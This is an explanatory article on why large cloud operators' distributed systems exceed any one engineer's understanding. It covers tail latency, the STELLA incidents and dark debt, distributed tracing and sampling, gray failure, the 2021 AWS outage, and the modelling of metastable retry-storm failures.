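# How large cloud operators run distributed systems that no single engineer understands

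## What it means that no single engineer understands the system

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Cloudflare are hyperscale operators, companies that run services on huge numbers of servers in many data centres. Their products are distributed systems, meaning programs on many machines that work together by sending messages, any of which can arrive late, twice or not at all. One product may depend on thousands of separate programs, called services, each maintained by its own team. No one at these companies can predict how all the services will behave together. The products are still so reliable that, according to Google, people load its home page to check their internet connection.

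### The path of one request

Google explains its production environment with an imaginary service that finds where a given word occurs in Shakespeare. When a user enters the service's name in a browser, the browser uses the domain name system (DNS) to look up the numerical address it needs to connect. Google's DNS server chooses a suitable server with the help of a load balancer, a program that tracks how busy the servers in each part of the world are, and returns that server's address. The browser connects to this general front-end server, which identifies the product requested, uses the load balancer to find an available Shakespeare server and forwards the request. The Shakespeare server then uses the load balancer to find an available backend server, which reads the answer from a database. The reply returns along the same chain, and the whole process takes no more than a few hundred milliseconds.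 Many real services also keep recent answers in a cache, a store in fast memory, to reduce the load on the database. A single lookup uses the load balancer three times, and Google acknowledges that a failing load balancer "would wreak havoc".

Parts of this chain break constantly. In a single Google cluster (one or more rows of server racks), thousands of machines and thousands of hard disks fail in a typical year. Software handles most of these failures. Google's cluster manager, Borg, monitors every program it has started and restarts any that malfunctions, killing it first and possibly moving it to another machine. Load balancers commonly send servers small test requests at short intervals, called health checks, and stop sending users to a server that fails them. A program waiting for a server that doesn't respond stops waiting after a set time, called a timeout, and often sends the request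 again, which is called a retry.

Planners also add spare capacity. Each copy of the Shakespeare backend handles about 100 queries a second and Google expects a peak of 3,470, so 35 copies would be enough. Google plans for at least 37, because an update takes one copy out of service and a machine might fail during the update. According to a footnote, this calculation assumes that the chance of two simultaneous failures is negligible, and a shared network switch or power supply could make that assumption false.

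Operators set a reliability target for a service, called a service level objective, such as answering 99.9% of requests within a set time. When the service falls well short, an alert goes to the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond at any hour. Google's "The Calculus of Service Availability" examines how a service's availability is affected by that of its critical dependencies. If a service needs ten others, and each works 99.9% of the time and fails independently, all ten are up together only 99.0% of the time.

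Operators also divide their fleets so that failures stay small. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has separate geographical regions, such as Ireland, each with several availability zones. According to AWS's *Zonal services*, the parts of a zonal service in one zone do not depend on parts in another, so zones fail independently. All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) recounts that the designers considered a seamless global network, in which the storage service S3 would have been one big store, but chose separate regions after realizing that errors could spread across such a network.

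Each service is further divided into a control plane, which creates, changes and deletes resources, and a data plane, which does the service's actual work. For example, the control plane starts a virtual machine, which is part of the data plane once it is running. Control planes are statistically more likely to fail, as AWS's *Static stability* notes, so AWS designs data planes to keep their existing state and continue working without new instructions.

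### Behaviour that belongs to no part

Engineers can test every service in a system and still misjudge how the whole system will perform. *The Tail at Scale* (2013), by Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso of Google, gives the standard example. Suppose a server usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a full second once in every hundred requests. A user who needs only that server waits a second 1% of the time. But a web search goes out to many servers at once, each holding part of the data, and the answer is complete only when the slowest has replied. With 100 servers, the chance that all of them are quick is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of users wait at least a second. Delays can remain common in a larger service even if its servers are much better. If only one request in 10,000 is slow but each user's request needs 2,000 servers, almost one user in five still waits.

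This is a simple case of emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole system that comes from interactions between its parts and is not visible in any part alone. Anyone who knows the number of servers can do the calculation, but even this calculation depends on whether the servers slow down independently of one another, which no server's own measurements show. If all 100 slowed down at the same moments, only 1% of users would notice.

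Dean and Barroso found the effect in a real Google service. A single server replied within 10 milliseconds 99% of the time, but the service had to wait 140 milliseconds to have every server's reply 99% of the time. Their remedy is the hedged request. If the first server has not replied after a short delay, the service sends a copy of the request to another server that holds the same data and uses whichever answer comes first. In a test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending the copy after 10 milliseconds cut the time within which 99.9% of attempts finished from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, while adding 2% more requests. Nobody had to find out why any particular server was slow. But the technique works only if whatever slows the first server does not also slow the second, so it too relies on a fact about the whole system.

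Simple counting suggests why people lose track of such interactions. Adrian Colyer, a computing writer, points out that the possible interactions between n components grow roughly as n², and that if each component can be either up or down, there are 2ⁿ possible states. A hundred services make 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ combinations of up and down. Most will never matter, but a design diagram is a poor guide to which ones will. If A communicates only with B, and B only with C, A and C can still interfere with each other through a shared disk or network.

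An outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026 shows how long a chain of causes can get. Lorin Hochstein, a site reliability engineer whose job is to keep running software healthy, retells it in *Dear researchers* (2026). A new internal service began sending messages that each listed fifteen to twenty thousand items. The program handling them opened a separate network connection for every item at the same time, until the machine ran out of port numbers for connections. The failures produced many error messages, and the program's other work waited while it wrote them to disk. The operating system created many extra threads to cope, the threads used up memory, the program kept pausing to reclaim memory, and finally the operating system killed it. During the outage, Bluesky wrongly blamed an outside provider on its status page. The engineers restored service by making connections from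 randomly chosen local addresses, which increased the supply of ports, and found the underlying cause only afterwards. Bluesky is far smaller than a hyperscale operator, so size alone does not explain outages of this sort.

### Exactly what nobody understands

The claim that no single engineer understands a large distributed system means that nobody has a model of the whole accurate enough to predict what it will do, especially in conditions that have not come up before. Each part may still have someone who understands it well, and engineers may be able to explain an outage in detail afterwards even though none of them foresaw it.

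People have long understood complicated technology only in part. *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026), a post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, quotes Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, who heard a sociologist complain that fewer than 20% of people know how their telephone works. Bucciarelli wondered whether the sociologist knew. The sociologist might have understood the physics of the handset, but perhaps not how long-distance calls are routed, echoes are suppressed, satellite links work, or telephone companies are financed and regulated.

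Several readers objected that the telephone is the wrong comparison, and I think the distinction they drew is needed here.

Several readers of the post objected that the telephone is a poor comparison. One commenter, who links to a post by the strategist Simon Wardley, argues that an executive who never looks at code depends on a chain of people who do. Someone in that chain understands the code, or could at least recover that understanding. A company can manage without anyone understanding the whole system as long as this is true of each part. The commenter worries that code from language models will create parts that nobody understands.

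Some companies already have parts of their software that nobody understands. *Nobody knows how large software products work* (Goedecke, 2025) describes large firms where only a handful of people, and sometimes nobody, can say whether a certain kind of customer has access to a certain feature. Documentation rarely settles the question, because the software changes faster than people can describe it and much of its behaviour follows from default settings that nobody chose. When a healthy team owns the code, someone usually knows the answer offhand. A reorganisation can destroy that knowledge, and to recover it an engineer has to read the code, or change it and see what happens. This is one engineer's account, so it is unclear how often such knowledge is lost.

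Engineers can work without understanding the whole system because each service comes with what Surfing Complexity's *Taming complexity* (2020) calls a contract, which specifies what the service will return for a given input. A team needs to know only its own service and its neighbours' contracts. But a contract doesn't help once a service stops meeting it, or once a caller breaks a condition the service relied on, often an unwritten one. Bluesky's enormous messages look like an example. *The demon of the gaps* (2026), another of Hochstein's posts, argues that the division of knowledge then becomes an obstacle. Someone has to work out how the services fit together in a company organised so that nobody needs to know.

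In practice, a group assembles, each member with a mental model of a different part of the system, and builds enough of a joint picture to get the service running again. Having the right people present is not enough. Hochstein recalls missing the significance of a relevant remark that a colleague posted in the chat channel early in an incident. A lapse like that can make an incident last hours instead of minutes. So a group may understand less during an incident than its members know between them, and their joint picture usually covers only the part of the system that is in trouble.

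### The line of representation

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and later in computing, gave an account of why even experts' models go wrong. He described a "line of representation" that separates people from the code, the servers and the tools that build and install software. Everything that passes between people and this machinery goes through the line, which consists of screens, keyboards, dashboards, log files and command prompts. Because nobody sees the machinery directly, engineers infer what it is doing from representations, and when they type a command, they learn its effect only from another representation. Cook held that the people and the machinery make up one system, since each keeps changing the other.

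Pilots flying in cloud and doctors reading scans also work from representations. Software engineers have an unusual advantage, which Cook acknowledged, because they can read the source code of the failing system. The account shows that engineers' knowledge is inferred, not that it is poor, and inferred knowledge is no better than the displays and mental models behind it.

David Woods, a professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, argued that as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly. This claim, known as Woods' theorem, opens SNAFUcatchers' *STELLA* (2017), a report that Woods supervised. Despite the name, the report offers no proof. It also gives no measure of complexity or accuracy, so the rate of decline is unspecified. The counting argument above lends the claim some support, and so does the pace of change, since, as Cook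 observed, no model of such a system can be both complete and up to date. How much the inaccuracy matters from day to day is less clear, because an engineer who knows only that load balancers steer around dead servers will predict the system's behavior correctly most of the time. Woods' claim matters most in unusual conditions, and it concerns single agents, so it does not settle how accurate a group's understanding can be.

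### The STELLA workshop and dark debt

The STELLA report is the fullest attempt among these works to check such ideas against actual incidents. In March 2017, about 20 people from IBM, the online marketplace Etsy, the stock exchange IEX and Woods's laboratory at Ohio State met in New York for two days. The laboratory's researchers had already spent weeks observing work at the companies. Each company presented one incident it had chosen, and the others asked questions about it.

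One incident began with an attempt to set up a single test server. The installation failed because the version of Apache, the web server software, did not work with a new application, so someone changed the installation script to fetch the newest version. By default, the change applied to the whole fleet. An automatic process that checked for updates every ten minutes began installing the new Apache on several hundred servers, where Apache would not start. The monitoring tools also needed Apache, so engineers could not monitor the system as it degraded. The site kept running on a few servers whose update process happened to be broken.

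Another company's service for building and testing software stopped responding, and two rounds of restarts helped only briefly. The fault was in a message queue hosted by an outside supplier. The console showed the queue as healthy and the supplier assured the team that it was, but the service recovered once the team moved to a new queue.

In the remaining case, a system took far too long to start, and even the simplest typed command took minutes. Logstash, a program that processed log messages on another machine, had slowed down, and messages backed up on the main server. That server also ran a tool that recorded every command for auditors by writing it to the same log. Each command, including those engineers typed to diagnose the problem, therefore hung until a timeout released it.

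The report found the same pattern in all three. Several latent factors, present for weeks or months, combined to make the system vulnerable, and then a minor event or near-normal conditions triggered the failure. Queues and backup mechanisms absorbed the effects until they ran out. Experts were surprised in every case, typically by a dependency they had not known about, and a common reaction was "I didn't know that it worked this way." They coped by quickly revising their incomplete models of the system as they worked.

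The participants drew the idea of dark debt from this. The name plays on technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for hasty code that slows later work. Programmers can see technical debt in the code and remove it by rewriting. Dark debt lies in interactions between parts, so inspecting the parts does not reveal it, and it stays hidden until an incident exposes it. It differs slightly from a latent defect, which is a fault already in production that does no harm until particular conditions occur. With dark debt, each part may be acceptable on its own. The report lists ten public failures that fit this pattern, including those at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, Facebook in 2015 and Delta Air Lines in 2016.

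One weakness of the idea is that if dark debt is by definition invisible beforehand, nobody can measure how much of it a system carries, and almost any surprising outage will count as an instance afterwards. The report responds to the likely objection that careful design, code review and testing would prevent dark debt by noting that the companies with these outages already used such methods. That shows that the methods let some failures through, but not how many they stopped. It also doesn't rule out that other methods, such as deliberately injecting faults, could expose dangerous interactions early.

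In all three incidents, experienced teams at quite different businesses met failures that they had not foreseen and that arose from combinations of factors. This is enough to establish that such failures happen, but not how common they are compared with failures that have a single obvious cause, because the companies chose their own cases and presumably chose interesting ones. Engineers handled all three before a full outage, so there is no failed response to compare with the successful ones. The researchers brought a developed theory from earlier studies of nuclear plants and other hazardous work, and their finding that there was no root cause partly reflects that theory. Another investigator might have called the change to the Apache script the cause and stopped there. The workshop's confidentiality rule also keeps outsiders from checking the accounts, and the one case with a stated size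 involved hundreds of servers, far fewer than a hyperscale operator runs. More cases would help with most of these problems, and in 2026 Hochstein was still asking researchers to study software incidents and publish what they found.

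## Observability and tracing: what can be learned from a running system

Engineers can measure what a system is doing even when they cannot predict its behavior. Observability is how well they can work out the internal state of a running system from the data it emits. Monitoring is narrower and means watching for faults that somebody anticipated, for example by setting an alert for when more than 0.1% of requests fail. Good observability lets engineers answer questions that nobody had in mind when they wrote the software, such as why pages have become slow only for people in one country who use one version of a browser. Engineers may still have to find the cause of what they observe, because data can show that a database took 400 milliseconds to reply without showing why.

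Most data about a running system consists of metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number recorded at regular intervals, such as requests per second. Metrics need little storage, since a counter takes up the same space whether it counts ten failures or ten million, but engineers can't tell from a count which requests failed. A log is a series of timestamped messages that a program writes about individual events. Logs hold more detail, but a busy server mixes together messages about thousands of requests, and each server keeps its own log. A trace records one request's path through all the services it reaches.

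Google built its tracing system, Dapper, because engineers could see that web searches were slow but not which service was responsible. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) explain in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* that one search could involve thousands of machines, and that teams added or changed services from week to week. Even Google's most experienced engineers "routinely guess wrong" about the cause of slow responses.

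### Following one request

When a request arrives, Dapper gives it a trace identifier, a random 64-bit number. Each step in handling the request, usually a call from one service to another, is called a span. A span has an identifier, a start and end time, and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. The calling service sends the trace and span identifiers along with the call so the next service can label its records with them. Nearly all of Google's programs used the same library for calls between machines, so the Dapper team could put the tracing code there and few other teams had to change anything.

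Each machine writes its spans to a local file. A background program collects them, and a central database stores spans with the same trace identifier together. Half of the data arrived within 15 seconds, though at times the slowest 2% could take many hours. The machines' clocks disagree slightly, but Dapper's tools limit the error using the fact that a server cannot receive a request before the caller sends it, or send a reply after the caller receives it.

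Facebook, now Meta, wanted its traces to include browsers and phones, as well as programs that queue work, which fit badly into a tree of calls. *Canopy* (Kaldor, Mace and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that records individual events and assembles them into larger steps afterwards, and that processed 1.3 billion traces a day. Companies without their own tracing system can use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose common libraries and data formats let software from different makers contribute to the same trace. It organises traces into spans and can link one trace to another, for example when a service carries on working after it has replied.

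### A small trace worked by hand

The Dapper paper describes a request that passes through five servers. The front end, A, calls B and C. B can reply at once, but C needs answers from D and E first. Suppose the spans have these times, in milliseconds after the request arrives:

| Span | Server | Parent span | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 120 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 5 | 115 |
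| 4 | D | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | E | 3 | 40 | 110 |

The records may arrive in any order, but the parent column is enough to rebuild the tree. Working backwards from the end then gives the critical path, the chain of work that determines the total time. A finished at 120 because C replied at 115. C had been waiting for E, which replied at 110, and C had called E only at 40, when D replied. The critical path is therefore 5 milliseconds in A, 5 in C, 30 in D, 70 in E, 5 more in C and 5 more in A, which add up to 120. Halving E's time would save 35 milliseconds, while even an instant reply from B would save nothing because B is not on the path.

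If C called D and E at the same time, the request would take only 90 milliseconds. The trace doesn't show whether C could do this, since C may need something from D, such as a credential, before it can call E. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) reports the same limitation in Canopy's traces. More traces can help, because if the two calls ever overlap, C evidently doesn't have to wait.

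The trace also doesn't show why E took 70 milliseconds. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledge that Dapper is good at locating a slowdown but does not always reveal the cause. E may have been working through earlier requests. If E saves up several requests and writes them to disk together, the trace can attribute the time for the whole batch to one request. For privacy, Dapper also leaves out the contents of messages unless a developer chooses to record some of them. The Bluesky outage began with messages that each listed thousands of items, and a trace of this kind would have shown a slow step but not the length of the list.

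### From a trace to a diagnosis

In March 2017, the average time to display the first part of a Facebook page rose by 300 milliseconds, or about 13%. Engineers used Canopy to divide the critical path by type of work. Time on the servers and the network had barely changed, but browsers were spending longer running code and fetching files. Facebook's servers predict which files a page will need and send them early, and the data showed that the predictions for style sheets had become less accurate. The engineers then broke the data down by part of the page and found one part that needed an extra 10 kilobytes of style sheets because of a new feature. Nobody had adjusted the prediction mechanism for the feature, so the engineers reconfigured it, which fixed the problem.

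Ordinary monitoring of page-load times could have detected this slowdown, but engineers needed traces to locate it and had to know what to look for next to explain it. Kaldor and colleagues report that successful diagnosis at Facebook usually relied on engineers' intuition, and that Canopy was meant to let them test their guesses quickly. Some companies now also have language models read such data. In another case at Facebook, an engineer who was looking through the data without any particular complaint to investigate was surprised to find that a low-priority part of the page, which suggested content to users, was delaying the most urgent part. The cause was a bug in how the servers handled postponed work.

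Google's engineers likewise used Dapper to find many resource-intensive search queries that resulted from unintended interactions between services. These were often easy to fix once identified. Tracing can therefore expose emergent behaviour that no team would find by studying its own service. However, the evidence comes from the people who built the tools, and they chose which successes to describe. They don't report how often engineers looked at traces and learned nothing useful.

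### Sampling

Tracing every request can slow a system down. When Google did so in a web search cluster, average response time rose by 16.3%. When it traced one request in 1,024, the effect was too small to measure. Operators therefore usually keep a sample, and the simplest method is to decide at random, at the start of each request, whether to trace it.

Sampling traces works well for common problems but often misses rare ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests an hour and keeps 1 trace in 1,000. A problem that affects 1% of requests will appear in about 100 traces every hour. A fault that affects 1 request in 100,000 still harms 100 requests an hour, but it will appear in only one trace every ten hours on average. If the fault lasts for one hour, the chance of capturing even one example is a little under 10%. Sigelman and colleagues argue that heavy sampling does little harm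 in busy services because any notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times, but at this sampling rate a thousand occurrences yield only one trace on average.

Operators can improve on a fixed sampling rate. Google began to aim for a set number of traces per unit of time, so that services with little traffic would record a larger share of their requests. Facebook's teams could choose to trace particular kinds of request, or requests in a particular data centre, which helps a team that already suspects where a problem is.

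The alternative is to decide after the request has ended and keep every trace that shows an error or a long delay. In the example above, this would preserve all 100 faulty traces an hour, unless the fault produced a wrong answer without an error or delay. The method reduces long-term storage, but services still have to record all 10 million requests and hold the records until the decision is made. Canopy does this on a small scale in the browser, which keeps its events in memory until the server decides whether to trace the request, and then sends or discards them. Kaldor and colleagues considered this impractical for requests that spread across many services, because every service holding data would have to be notified of a decision to discard it.

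*The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) distinguishes studying common cases, such as a system's overall resource use, from studying edge cases. Random sampling at the start suits the common cases. Until they become outages, most of the surprises in the previous section look more like edge cases.

### Traces from Meta and Alibaba

Huye and colleagues' study of Meta gives an idea of how much there is to observe. On 21 December 2022, Meta had 18,500 active services running as more than 12 million copies. The number of services depends on the definition, since one platform registered each machine-learning model it hosted as a separate service. Without that platform and another system that fitted the definition poorly, the researchers counted 7,400. Over 22 months, the number of running copies almost doubled. About 180,000 new service names appeared and roughly nine in ten later disappeared, though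 the model platform accounted for most of this turnover. Among the regular services, 40% existed throughout the period.

Winchester, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity at Scale*, studied two weeks of data recorded in 2022 at the Chinese internet company Alibaba. About 65,000 services made 97 billion calls to one another. During the two weeks, 64 services appeared and 157 were retired. Requests produced almost 80 million different sets of calls, even when the researchers ignored order and repeats. Many kinds of request had one usual set of calls, but 35% of the exceptions shared less than half of their calls with that set.

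A map of which services called which over the two weeks was also a poor guide to the calls at any particular moment. The service that called the fifth-largest number of others over the whole period ranked only 19,774th by the average number it called in a given minute. Call traces also miss interference between services that share a machine, and Alibaba's machines ran an average of about 15 service copies each.

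Traces also have gaps. At Meta, a branch of a trace may stop early because a service has reached its limit on trace data or has no tracing code, or because records were lost. Deep branches were affected most. In traces of the service that ranks items such as posts, 80% of the call paths that reached the third level ended there at a service that had left no record of its own. Most traces of this service were too shallow to be affected.

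*Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024) examines the traces that Alibaba published for researchers. In 35% of the 2021 traces and 11% of the 2022 traces, at least one call in the middle of the path had no record at all. Some missing calls can be reconstructed, because Alibaba's identifiers show each call's position. If A calls B in call 0.2, and C calls D in call 0.2.1.1, then the missing call 0.2.1 must be B calling C. Using clues like this, the researchers' program raised the share of fully connected traces from 58% to 84% for 2021 and from 86% to 99% for 2022. But a call missing from the end of a branch leaves no such clue, so a trace can look complete when it isn't. Alibaba's own engineers may have better data, since Winchester and colleagues suspect that some of the gaps arose when the company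 prepared the traces for publication.

### Gray failure

In a gray failure, a component partly works, but many safeguards assume that it either works or stops. A server with a failing disk, for instance, may answer health checks from memory but time out on every request that needs the disk, so the load balancer keeps sending it users. According to the talk *Harnessing System Observability for Modeling and Detecting Gray Failures*, the key feature of such failures is "differential observability", meaning that one part of the system has evidence of the fault and another does not. Typically, clients experience the failure while the health monitor reports nothing wrong. The message queue in the STELLA workshop, which its supplier's console showed as healthy, was probably an example.

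Gray failure complicates the definition of observability, because what engineers can work out depends on whose measurements they have. More data from the server won't help if none of it measures what clients experience. Traces can help because they can include measurements from both ends of a call. Alibaba's tracing system, for example, is meant to record both how long the caller waited and how long the called service spent on the request. If the caller waited two seconds and the service records five milliseconds of work, the delay arose outside that work, perhaps in the network or a queue. Sampling can still miss a rare gray failure, so it also makes sense to count errors at the client, which adds much less overhead than tracing every request.

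### The AWS outage of December 2021

Engineers also need monitoring data to reach them during an outage. On 7 December 2021, AWS lost much of the monitoring data for its own network in Northern Virginia. Its monitoring and other basic services, such as internal DNS, ran on an internal network, and a set of network devices connected that network to the main one used by customers. At 7:30 a.m. Pacific time, an automatic attempt to add capacity to one service caused many programs on the internal network to open connections at once, which overwhelmed the devices. Delays led to retries, which added to the congestion, and the congestion cut off the real-time data that engineers needed to find its source.

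Without monitoring data, AWS engineers turned to logs and first noticed a high rate of internal DNS errors (AWS, 2021). Every service depended on DNS, and DNS traffic seemed to be adding to the congestion, so they moved that traffic to other paths. By 9:28 a.m. the DNS errors had stopped and several services had improved, but the congestion continued and the monitoring data was still missing. The engineers then identified the largest sources of traffic, separated or disabled some of them, and added network capacity. The network devices recovered fully at 2:22 p.m., almost seven hours after the incident began.

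The logs were accurate, and acting on them helped, but the engineers first found a symptom rather than the cause. It is hard to know how much time better data would have saved. AWS also blames the slow progress on its deployment tools, which ran on the same congested network, and on the need for caution while many customers' applications were still working. It does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

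Customers had trouble seeing what was happening too. Data from CloudWatch, the AWS service they use to monitor their own applications, arrived late, and some was never recorded. The congestion also interfered with the public status page's planned switch to a standby region, and AWS could not update the page until 8:22. AWS later promised a clearer status page and a support system that would run across several regions. It also changed the network configuration to protect the devices, but announced no separate route for its engineers' monitoring data.

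## Metastable failures: collapses that outlast their cause

During the AWS outage of December 2021, delays led programs to retry, and the retries added to the congestion causing the delays. A loop like this can keep a system down for hours after the event that started it has ended. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named such outages metastable failures in 2021, using simplified examples from Facebook. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) restates and extends their framework.

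The framework distinguishes three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough that the system recovers by itself from a temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the load is higher, and the system handles it only as long as no temporary overload occurs. In the metastable state, the system is permanently overloaded, and its goodput, the useful work it completes per second, is close to zero. The trigger is the event that pushes a vulnerable system into collapse, and the sustaining effect is the feedback loop that keeps it there.

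An ordinary overload ends soon after demand falls below capacity, while a metastable failure continues. A cascading failure spreads, for example when a failed server's traffic moves to the next server and overloads that one too. The term describes how a failure grows, not whether it persists. A failure can be both cascading and metastable, and Huang and colleagues list cascading overload as the sustaining effect in one outage at Google and one at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

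Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache in front of it answers 90% of requests, the database receives only one in ten, and together they can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times its capacity. If the cache refills only from database answers that arrive in time, the overloaded database answers too late to refill it, and the overload continues. Vulnerability is also a matter of degree, since a system may survive a short or small trigger and collapse under a longer or larger one. Huang and colleagues describe the choice of how vulnerable to be as a "best guess", because operators can't work out the consequences in a large system.

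Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, objected that the idea was already known in other fields. He has a point. Mathematicians who study random processes have long had a theory of systems that linger in one condition before moving to another, and engineers already had names for particular cases, such as "retry storm" and "death spiral". Bronson and colleagues' contribution was to recognise that outages that look different have the same structure.

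### A queue that never empties

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A server handles 10 requests a second, and its clients normally send 5. A client that gets no answer within 5 seconds sends the request again, up to five times. Requests wait in a queue with room for 150. The researchers simulated five minutes at the normal load, a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, and another half hour at the normal load.

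When the surge begins, the queue grows by 5 requests a second. After 10 seconds it holds 50, and since the server handles 10 a second, a new request waits about 5 seconds. From then on, clients time out before their answers arrive and resend their requests, so the queue grows even faster. Once it holds 150 requests, the wait is 15 seconds, and the server is working at full speed on requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

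The surge then ends, and 5 new requests a second arrive at a server that can handle 10. The queue would shrink if these were the only arrivals. But every answer still comes too late, so each request leads to up to five retries, and the 5 new requests become up to 30 attempts a second. These retries keep the queue full and the answers late, which causes more retries, and the server in the simulation remained stuck in this loop.

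The outcome changes if the queue has room for only 35 requests. A full queue then means a wait of about 3.5 seconds. During the surge the server turns away requests that don't fit, but it answers nearly all the others in time. After the surge the simulated server recovers because it completes 10 useful answers a second while only 5 new requests arrive, so it can work off the backlog, including retries of the requests it turned away.

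With the long queue, a collapsed server receives six attempts for every request, so it can catch up only if fewer than about 1.7 new requests arrive each second. The normal load of 5 per second would look comfortable on a dashboard because it is half the server's capacity. The operator would need three times the capacity to make that load stable with hardware alone. For this surge, shortening the queue achieves the same without new hardware.

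### How common metastable failures are

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. They added one from Twitter, where two of the researchers worked, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. One of the 22 failures was the AWS outage of December 2021. By the researchers' count, metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. A later example is the October 2025 collapse of the system that manages servers for EC2, AWS's virtual machine service.

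Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Other sustaining effects included expensive error handling and threads competing for the same lock. At Twitter, a failure was sustained by garbage collection, which reclaims memory a program no longer needs. An overloaded program can spend more time on garbage collection, leaving less for requests. This reduces capacity, whereas retries increase load. Huang and colleagues divide triggers the same way, into those that raise load, such as a burst of traffic, and those that lower capacity, such as a power loss or a faulty update.

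About 45% of the triggers were latent bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes. Load spikes contributed to about 35% of incidents, and 45% of incidents had more than one trigger. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered partly by cutting the load directly, and in others they restarted servers to clear the queues.

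Many public reports lack detail, so the researchers had to judge whether a sustaining effect was present and marked some cases as only plausible. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, so metastable failures that engineers ended quickly are probably missing. The figure of 4 in 15 is more informative than the total of 22 because it shows what share of outages were metastable, but it covers only one company's worst outages.

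### Predicting a collapse

Load tests could reveal a vulnerable configuration, but queue lengths, timeouts, retry rules and traffic combine in far too many ways to test them all. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, therefore use quick calculations to choose a few resource-intensive tests. An engineer describes the service in a short program that lists its queues, threads, timeouts and retry rules. The program simulates the service's actual work with a delay.

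The first tool turns this description into a Markov chain, a model in which the system moves at random from one state to the next, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is defined by the number of requests at the server and the number waiting to be retried. Within milliseconds, the tool draws a chart with an arrow from each state to the one most likely to come next. In the example, the arrows begin to point towards collapse when about 40 requests are queued and at least 30 are waiting to be retried. The hand calculation gave 50 queued requests, but real waits vary around the average, so trouble can start earlier.

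A simulator then follows individual requests with exact timers, which takes minutes. Next, an emulator runs for hours on AWS's own infrastructure with its real communication software, but sleeps instead of doing any work. Finally, engineers stress-test the real service at the settings where the other tools predict it will collapse. Thousands of Markov calculations can narrow the search to a few dozen simulations. If two tools give different results, the researchers use the more realistic one to correct the other.

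The models sometimes disagree. The Markov chain replaces exact timers with average rates, and its numerical predictions get worse as retries multiply, which is when engineers most need them. In the emulated collapse, retries made up a 20% larger fraction of requests than in the simulation, and the researchers had not yet found out why. They had simulated at most three dependent services together. They also concede that operators get little practical value from any of the models until a test on the real system confirms the prediction.

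*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) analyzes these failures mathematically. In one example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Without retries, a full queue shrinks by an average of 0.5 requests a second, so 100 waiting requests take about 200 seconds to clear. With a 9-second timeout and three retries, a load spike filled the queue, which still had not emptied 600 seconds after the spike ended. The standard model without retries can be stable or unstable but not metastable, which partly explains why queueing theorists paid the subject so little attention.

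Roughly, a Markov chain is metastable if it has two or more groups of states such that the system quickly falls into one of them but takes much longer to move between them. Healthy operation is one such group and collapse is another. Alvaro and colleagues express this through escape probabilities, which are very small for a state inside a group. They show that metastability also appears in the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition rates, which determine how quickly the system's state stops depending on where it started.

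A two-state system is enough to see why. Suppose a healthy service collapses once in 1,000 hours on average, and a collapsed one recovers unaided after 10 hours on average. The rates are 0.001 and 0.1 an hour, and the matrix is

| From | To healthy | To collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Collapsed | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0, which every such matrix has, and −0.101. The effect of the starting state therefore fades at about 10% an hour, which is extremely slow for a server whose queue changes several times a second. An eigenvalue this close to zero, and far from those that describe the queue's ordinary fluctuations, is the sign of metastability.

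Operators can use this to estimate how long recovery will take. In the example, the expected recovery time rises sharply once the queue has room for more than about 75 requests. If the operator throttles arrivals from 9.5 to 8 requests a second, the server recovers quickly. Such estimates are reliable only after the researchers have adjusted the model to match short simulation runs. Alvaro and colleagues report that models of three or fewer servers reproduced many of a hyperscale operator's problems within hours, which had previously taken weeks. Reproducing a known problem is easier than finding an unknown one, though, because the engineers already know which few servers to model.

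### Whether overload is essential

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that the earlier work describes symptoms and that the underlying fault is a cycle of components. Each component would recover from a disturbance if left alone, but its recovery disturbs another component in the cycle. They measure how far a component is from its desired condition with a number called a potential. In a faulty cycle, an action that lowers one component's potential raises another's.

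In a retry storm, the client program sends another copy of a request when an answer is late, and the server works through its queue in order. Each rule is reasonable alone, but in combination the copies lengthen the queue and the longer queue produces more copies. The server also spends time answering requests it has already answered, so its useful capacity falls as the load rises.

The cycle exists even while the system is healthy. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a server that handles 35 requests per time step under a normal load of 30, with a retry after every four steps. It recovered from a small surge but not from a large one. They attribute the collapse to scheduling, the order in which components act, because the harmful interactions keep happening before the system can settle. If the server handles new requests before retries, for example by using separate queues, the failure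 can disappear without reducing the load.

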